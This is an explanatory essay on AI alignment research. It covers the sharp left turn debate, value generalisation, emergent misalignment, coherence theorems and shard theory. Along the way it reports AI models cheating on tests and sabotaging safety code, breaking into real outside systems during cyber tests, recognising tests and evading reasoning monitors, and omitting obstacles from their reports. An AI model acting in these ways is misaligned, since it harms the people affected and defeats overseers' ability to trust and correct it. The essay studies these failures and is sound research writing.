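He accepts that AI abilities could still grow quickly, because AI could speed up AI research or gather its own training data. To judge whether alignment would survive, he listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances. He expected none of the 88 combinations to fail badly, except for methods that rely on a network's internal structure, but he did not test this prediction. One reader objected that small engineering advances are the wrong test, since larger ones would change much more of the system at once.

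In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes agrees that evolution is too unlike AI training to predict much, but finds Pope's explanation incomplete because progress takes more than passing on ideas. People also have to pick out the good ideas and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data. Byrnes expects AI to learn this way eventually. Each discovery would then change what the AI could do and how it understood the world, so it would keep creating new situations for itself.

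He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. She gives humans drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and leaves. When she returns, their brains have barely changed, but they live in ways she never expected. He doesn't specify exactly what she wanted, so it's unclear whether she would be pleased. People also disagree about how well evolution itself did. Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell argue that it did rather well, since most people still want children and humanity hasn't died out.

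Pope gives good reasons not to treat evolution as evidence that AI will suddenly become much more capable. He does less to answer Soares's other argument, that training corrects mistaken beliefs but not goals that differ from the intended ones only in situations outside training. That argument doesn't depend on evolution, and researchers can test parts of it on neural networks.

### Are values easier to learn than skills?

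*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) argues the reverse of the usual claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, on the grounds that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and people can tell whether an imagined event would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Byrnes, explaining this view, gives the example of someone who firmly opposes making a super-plague but has no idea how to make one. Young children also know what they want long before they can get it.

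Millidge finds support in how developers train language models. The reward model, which predicts human ratings, is often a small addition to the main network, sometimes a single layer. The main network has already learned a lot about human values from text, because people write about them constantly. Millidge adds that an AI unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, while uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to work around.

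These points show that an AI can learn to judge well, but not that it will act on those judgements. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a similar objection, arguing that training favours simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new cases more than it helps alignment. On this view, the main obstacle isn't that the AI will be confused about what its supervisors want.

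An AI could understand people and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and 30 times they mistakenly prefer a flattering answer to a true one. An AI that aims at truth agrees with them 970 times. One that aims at approval can agree all 1,000 times, so training favours approval. A cleverer AI would be better at predicting the raters' mistakes.

Millidge concedes that an AI trained hard against a weaker reward model may find and exploit that model's errors, and that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habits.

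Byrnes thinks the two camps disagree mainly because they picture different amounts of supervision. When a person and an AI assistant discover something while working together, the person can say what they want in light of it. Millidge's argument works well in that case. If the AI makes one discovery after another alone, its trained obedience has to last through repeated changes in its concepts and options without anyone's help. Byrnes allows that it might, because the AI could confine its inventiveness to the assigned task. But he knows of no sure way to stop it from rethinking its own goals as well, and he leans towards pessimism.

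On this account, the AI systems of 2025 couldn't settle the argument, because they improved when people gave each new model more data and better training, and hardly at all by building on their own discoveries. That has become less true. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Byrnes distinguishes an AI that helps to build its successor from one that keeps learning by itself, but in both cases people do less of the work.

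### How good do an AI's motives have to be?

In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that a powerful AI acting on those drives would destroy everything people value.

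Carlsmith accepts that an AI's drives may well be strange, and that an AI which reshaped the world to suit a slightly wrong goal would leave almost nothing of value. But he thinks developers need only an AI that follows instructions and refuses any chance to seize power, not one they could trust to reshape the world. Such an AI would object to seizing power in itself, as an honest person refuses to lie even to prevent five later lies.

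Carlsmith thinks refusals of this kind can tolerate some error. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is as safe as the first if honesty and schmonesty agree in every dangerous situation it meets. He compares the second AI to a program that recognises cats in unfamiliar photographs well enough to be useful, despite making mistakes no person would. The program would need a more accurate idea of a cat to produce the most catlike image possible.

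Carlsmith also questions the assumption that taking over would be easy. Yudkowsky and Soares think one ambitious drive among many would be enough to make a powerful AI seek control, because they expect it to have so many low-risk routes to power that even a slight desire for power would be decisive. If people can close off most of those routes, the AI's fear of failure and its reluctance to break rules may outweigh its ambition.

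However, when an AI looks for the best plan its scruples allow, a wider search is more likely to turn up a harmful plan that they wrongly permit. If one plan in every million is like this, an AI that considers ten plans will almost never come across one, but an AI that considers ten million will come across about ten, and may choose one of them if it does the job better. Carlsmith treats a version of this problem, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor", as one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. He adds that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that his argument offers no extra protection against an AI that pretends to be aligned.

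He also makes the fair complaint that pessimists often treat an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence against alignment, but don't treat good behaviour in such situations as evidence for it. Experiments have now found many examples of both.

### How far trained conduct carries

Langosco and colleagues reported a well-known early case of goal misgeneralisation in 2022, in which an agent trained to collect a coin in the game CoinRun learned to run right instead. The agent failed in a new situation, but it ran and jumped as well as before, so no gain in ability caused the failure.

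Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour almost everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for enslaving humanity, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have been learning something from the apparent intention behind it.

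In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect from reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that allowed those cheats. As it learned to cheat, it also behaved much worse on tests for other misconduct. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do that.

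The researchers' attempt to repair the model is more troubling for tuned behaviour. After they trained it further with human feedback on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the repair had worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model went on cheating, but most of the wider misconduct never developed.

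Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They devoted 5% of the training to realistic conversations where it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model got the same amount of ordinary training instead.

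The model with the special training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to people, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the special training conversations were all about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On programming problems that nobody could solve without cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which still leaves a lot of cheating.

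The gains came from the rewards. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they compared.

Researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice, to test whether the models' good conduct would survive. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model with beneficial training |
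|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about its goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The bad advice spread much less to other subjects in the model with beneficial training. But Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, and that any reinforcement learning might have made its behaviour harder to change.

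Alignment may also be less of a single property than the debate assumes. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models' scores on many alignment tests and found an average correlation between two tests of only about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model's result on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another, even when its developers are familiar with all the test situations.

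OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to make good conduct generalize. Midtraining is an extra stage between learning to predict text and later training. The researchers made three versions of a network about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents, such as stories and news reports, in which an AI chooses to behave well. Another was trained on 230,000 in which an AI behaves badly, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

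On multiple-choice questions closely related to their training documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On five of seven sets of conversation tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same. On another set, the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better. On tests where the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

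The documents, whether good or bad, had less effect as the tests became less like them. The researchers suggest that 340 million tokens (word fragments) of fiction may have been too little. The method didn't work well in their tests, while Jagadeesh and colleagues got much broader effects by rewarding a model for what it did.

### AI systems in late 2026

Tests of recent models have found serious failures in situations their developers didn't intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

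Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The test instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious. Most of those records showed no sign of internet access, so four in 481 million doesn't measure how often the models misbehave when they get the chance.

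A weaker model might not have been able to break in, so greater ability made these failures more harmful. But the incidents don't show that greater ability caused them, because less capable versions of the same models might have made the same bad choices.

Failures can become less frequent while the total harm they cause grows. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about an earlier Mythos model, the model takes harmful or mistaken actions less often than its predecessors. But people are likely to give it more important work and supervise it less. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times the damage, the total damage is five times greater.

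Cheating doesn't simply increase with ability either. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A strong model can therefore have a low rate of detected cheating, but these figures can't isolate the effect of ability because the companies train their models differently.

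The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra may not hold outside tests. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when someone was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Gray Swan's figures don't show that this happened, but if models keep getting better at recognising tests, good results will become weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

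Developers have seen behaviour gradually improve in some respects and worsen in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved overall on beneficial traits from o3 to GPT-5.5, although willingness to accept correction remained a relative weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

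In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low", the Japanese outlet ITmedia reported. In one experiment behind the new rating, several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

METR reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic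 had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

If METR is right, these models' successors could become dangerous without any break in alignment, because they might have the same faults as today's models but be able to do more.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and now leads a centre working on a theoretical backup for today's methods, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that current training could lead steadily to disaster. He said it produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks AI takeover would be roughly 50% likely if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he stresses that any such number is a personal judgement.

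His account fits the earlier example, in which raters' mistakes rewarded an AI for seeking approval. It also fits what MacDiarmid and colleagues found when a model learned to cheat. Gray Swan's figures suggest that developers can greatly reduce visible cheating, but the figures can't show how much of the reduction comes from honesty and how much from better concealment.

### Has a gain in capability broken alignment?

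No public evidence yet shows a sudden break of the kind Soares describes. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to keep the alignment training the same, make the AI more capable, and see a previously reliable restraint fail because the AI could now reason its way around it.

The Anthropic experiment on cheating comes closest to showing that tuned behaviour fails when capabilities grow. Many kinds of misconduct rose sharply at about the time the model learned to cheat, so conduct can change abruptly during training. But the researchers had rewarded the model for cheating, and telling it that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misconduct. What the model learned from its rewards explains the change better than a general gain in ability does.

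In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, all three versions of the model gained ability when they later learned to reason. This training removed much of the difference that the documents had made, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to instil values early. But it also improved behaviour on every set of conversation tests except the one for blackmail. A gain in reasoning can therefore erase much of the effect of earlier training without making a model behave worse overall.

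Some people took the good behaviour of recent models as a reason to worry less. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explains in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (early 2026) that he left his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it because each model is only somewhat better than the last. David Dalrymple, who runs a British government research programme, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%.

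Others interviewed for the same article thought the main test was still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that researchers were working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected many methods to break down once models were far beyond human ability. According to Christiano, AI has since automated mathematics, without any reported collapse in trained behaviour. But this is only a partial test, because an AI that is great at mathematics isn't necessarily good at deceiving people or escaping their control.

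How reassuring it is that no break has appeared depends on when one was expected. Suppose someone gave a sharp left turn a 50% chance of ever happening, and thought that if it was coming, there was a 20% chance it would have appeared by now. Its absence should lower their estimate only to about 44%. If they had put the chance of its appearing by now at 80%, their estimate should fall to about 17%. Soares ties the turn to an AI that has mastered fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He names no lower level of ability by which it should already have appeared, so his account doesn't establish how likely we were to have seen it by now.

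Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the capabilities and tendencies of the company's models might change suddenly with scale. To look for problems before such a change, Pope suggested combining an alignment method with a technique that increases ability and measuring whether the alignment method works less well. Small advances would be the easiest to test, but the results would matter most for the large advances that his critics have in mind.

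## Do trained networks become the kind of agent the theory describes?

If tuned behaviour did fail as an AI became more capable, formal agent theory would help only if the same gain in capability made the AI more like the agents in the theorems. Those agents follow a single utility function in everything they do. Nobody writes a utility function into a neural network, so the theory's supporters need a reason to expect that a capable network will act as though it had one.

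### Money pumps

The usual reason for expecting trained networks to become this kind of agent is the coherence argument, in which inconsistent preferences lead an agent to waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C, then B, then A again, and it pays each time. It ends up with A again and $3 less. Economists call this a money pump.

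In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy sometimes does better and never does worse. Going round in this circle is dominated because the agent could have refused to trade. Similar arguments support the other conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If training penalizes waste, a capable AI should lose its inconsistencies, and an agent that meets all the conditions has a utility function.

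Shah objects that saying an agent has a utility function rules out almost no behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the same point about any behaviour. Even the agent in the money pump maximises a utility function that rewards trading in circles.

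One repair is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the world, such as the number of diamonds, which rules out the twitching robot. But this is an extra assumption about what the AI cares about, and it still doesn't produce long-term goals. An agent that cares only about getting its present answer right can have consistent preferences without caring about next year. Richard Ngo argued that a stronger case for AI becoming an expected-utility maximiser wouldn't help much until someone explained what that would mean for a real system, in a sense that doesn't apply to every system.

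In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) replied that coherence arguments still matter for an agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes. If the agent notices that its inconsistencies keep it from getting things it wants, it has a reason to remove them. That seems right, but it shows only the direction in which the agent would tend to change, not how strong that tendency would be.

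In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. People in AI safety often say there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists, because an agent can avoid those strategies without ranking all its options against each other.

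An agent might have no preference between a trip to Rome and a trip to Oslo, even when $10 is added to one of them. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would prefer the trip with the extra $10. A trader might get it to swap Rome with $10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without the $10, leaving it with the same trip and $10 less. The agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then loses nothing, but it still violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, that an agent can compare any two lotteries.

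A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the cited theorems are real and that Thornley needed a stronger case against the completeness condition. Others said they had only meant the looser claim that avoiding a particular kind of blunder gives an agent a particular kind of consistency. Thornley's example defeats the stronger claim. But each option the agent turns down also limits what it will accept later, so after many choices it could behave much like an agent with complete preferences.

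### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 23 language models meet these conditions. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it preferred, and required it to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

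They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

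The fit improved as models became larger. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in 25% of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had them in less than 1%. The theory requires a 50% chance of $100 to have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing, and larger models came closer to valuing gambles this way. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

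Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from the goal-preservation theorem. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. The models also had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

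Critics doubted that forced choices reveal values. In several cases the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. One critic offered GPT-4o-mini a choice between $30 and a person being saved from a terminal illness. The model chose the money in one order and almost always chose the life in the other. The critic also noted that the question describes the options as observations, so a model might treat them as news, and recovering from a serious illness is too common to be much news.

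Mazeika and colleagues answer that a model which always picks the first option is showing indifference, as a person with no preference might. Averaging over both orders turns such a model's answers into an even split, which the fitted function records correctly. This is a reasonable defence of the average, but it also means that a single choice may depend more on the question's wording than on any utility.

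*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) dealt with another weakness by making 20 models start work on what they chose. The models chose between two questions or between two professional tasks. On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. This weakened to −0.60 when the researchers excluded six models that strongly favoured one position. The same exclusion on the professional tasks left a correlation of only −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be chance.

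Wang, Lobanova and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, since an agent that contradicts itself because of the order of the options is still inconsistent. They also found preferences that don't obviously come from anything developers rewarded. Models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they write when given no direction.

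These experiments record what models choose when offered a choice, but an agent in the theorems uses its utility function for everything it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the writing without knowing which reward was on offer.

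| Comparison between two prompts | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked reward or low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the reward or no reward | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since a plea for effort made their work better, and they responded when the reward described was harmful. Their own rankings made no detectable difference. A network can therefore pass the coherence tests without having a utility function that drives its behaviour. The experiment covered only short pieces of writing, so it doesn't show whether the same would be true of a much more capable AI that worked towards a result for weeks.

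Tests that ask models for numbers have found less consistency than tests that ask them to choose between two options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. If a person would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, $20 should compensate them for getting the clock instead of the lamp. The models' answers didn't fit together in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The models were judging other people's preferences, so the results are weaker evidence about the models' own.

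In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked a model how likely various possibilities were, then looked for the costs and benefits that would best explain its decisions given those probabilities. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, this revealed only moderate consistency.

### Do larger models make more systematic mistakes?

An AI that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias, which is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter:

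error = bias² + variance.

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is near 0 if a model keeps making the same mistake and near 1 if its mistakes are random.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of a model's size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more systematic errors on easy questions and more random errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

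Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The networks seemed to learn which point to aim for before they could follow a steady path to it. From all these results, the researchers predicted that failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

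That prediction drew immediate criticism. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that the measure depends only on the proportions of an error, not its size. A nearly perfect model whose few remaining errors were random would count as extremely incoherent, and a rock as perfectly coherent. The critique adds that larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what it implied for superintelligence.

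*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) raises a more technical problem. It shows that when each attempt gives one definite answer, the measure depends heavily on whether the right answer is the most common one. If m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and q is the share that give the right one, bias² is roughly proportional to m − q and variance to 1 − m. With only one possible wrong answer, this gives the following results:

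| Right answers | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 45% | 55% | 82% |
| 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 100% |

By this measure, a model that improves from the first row to the third appears to become far more random. The measure then stays at its maximum while the model becomes almost completely reliable. This could make measured incoherence rise with model size on hard questions, which larger models are only beginning to get right. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* tried four other measures, and all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family. The evidence that larger models become less coherent is therefore weak.

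The correlation between longer reasoning and more scattered answers still holds, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible steps can justify more different answers than a short one, so the questions themselves might explain the scatter. Developers can also reduce the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, though an AI acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

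Exam questions also have right answers that developers meant to reward. Hägele and colleagues accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would learn the wrong objective well. These experiments didn't test cases where developers reward the wrong thing, as they do when raters prefer flattering answers.

### What competence requires

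*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that once an agent is capable enough to reach many different long-range goals, it must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. When it takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may have up to n steps in sequence and may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal of this length. The theorem is that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

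|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must press a blue button to aim for at most k openings in 100 pulls, or a red one to aim for more than k. A competent agent presses red when k is small and blue when k is large, switching at about k = 30. An observer who finds the switching point learns the probability from the agent's behaviour alone.

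With δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error in that 30% to about 7 percentage points for goals of 100 steps and 0.7 for goals of 10,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model. The model improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

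The result depends on the agent having long-range goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that only has to produce immediate results can be optimal without containing any information about these probabilities. The original theorem also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of that state.

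The theorem assumes competence rather than consistent preferences, so Shah's and Thornley's objections don't affect it. Proponents of formal theory want this kind of result because it applies to any agent that is good enough at its tasks, whatever its design. A network that contains such a model could in principle use it for tasks that never came up in training, which would help explain why capabilities generalise.

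But the theorem doesn't restrict the agent's goal. Someone supplies the goal as an input, and the agent has to do well whatever that goal is. A hospital robot that knows which corridors are usually empty can use this to deliver medicine or to steal it. If it learned the corridors wrongly, it would fail at both. This supports Soares's claim that training corrects beliefs but doesn't constrain the goal. It doesn't support the further claim that the AI will have a lasting goal of its own, because an agent that only follows instructions also satisfies the theorem.

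### One ruthless goal or many motives?

Byrnes expects future systems to be far more single-minded than language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism.

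Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, and aren't ruthless because most people aren't. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will turn to consequentialism, which means choosing whatever actions work. "It's good if the human is happy" then becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution gave people social instincts that limit this tendency, and he says nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI.

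Byrnes supports the argument with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and develop new sciences and industries like those humanity created. To do this, the models would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he expects their errors to build up until progress stopped. If they kept what worked, the influence of their original training on human text would gradually fade, until selection by results determined everything they did.

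One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replied that people also invent things by pursuing results, and they keep their social instincts while doing so. An AI that imitated people well enough, the commenter argued, would copy both. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the month of learning in a way that works for a completely new subject. The commenter also noted that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards results.

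Events since then have cast some doubt on Byrnes's account of language models. Christiano has said that AI has automated mathematics, which imitation alone can't easily explain. If that success came from rewarding correct results, developers have already started to add what Byrnes considers dangerous. But success in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, doesn't show how ruthless the same training would make an AI that ran a company.

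Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, gives a different picture of what reward produces. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) explains their view that each rewarding event strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile becomes more inclined to tell jokes, or to spend time with friends, in similar circumstances. Over many such events, the person acquires "shards", which are motives that become active in particular contexts. Reward shapes these motives, but the person doesn't come to want reward itself, or any other single thing.

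If networks learn in the same way, a trained AI might have one motive that is active when a user is upset and another when a program won't run. The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* adds that in a large network the shards could be quite intelligent and negotiate with one another. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment fits this picture, since preferences that appeared in forced choices had no effect on essay writing. But the result would be the same if the forced choices hadn't come from motives at all.

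ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, objects that the theory describes simple conditioning better than reasoning, which can change a person's values from the top down. Someone who concludes that eating animals is wrong may change what they do at home, in restaurants and at work all at once. A network that could reason about its own motives might likewise make them consistent with each other.

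Negotiation could have the same effect. Suppose an AI has two motives, helpfulness and caution, and each can veto any action. It then has gaps in its preferences of the kind Thornley describes, and a trader can't drain its money through a series of trades, because one motive or the other vetoes every losing trade. But the vetoes also block actions that would together benefit both motives. Suppose one action would raise helpfulness's score by 3 and lower caution's by 1, and a second would do the reverse. Each action would be vetoed, but if the motives agreed to allow both, each would gain 2. Motives that kept making such deals would end up approving whatever raised their combined score, and the AI would behave as though it had a single utility function.

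An AI that became coherent in this way would fit the theory without being ruthless, because caution would be part of what it maximised. That depends on whether caution influences the deals when they are made. The Anthropic model that behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent suggests how caution might have no influence. If an AI were cautious only when talking to people, and settled its long-term plans while working alone, its utility function could leave caution out.

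## Has the theory produced anything usable on trained networks?

Even if capable networks come to resemble the agents in the theorems, developers need a way to apply the theory to the networks they train, and critics have said for years that nobody has found one.

### The charge

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders, looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning or decision-making had helped someone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He found none. His main example was AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computation. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought MIRI was promising much more than inspiration.

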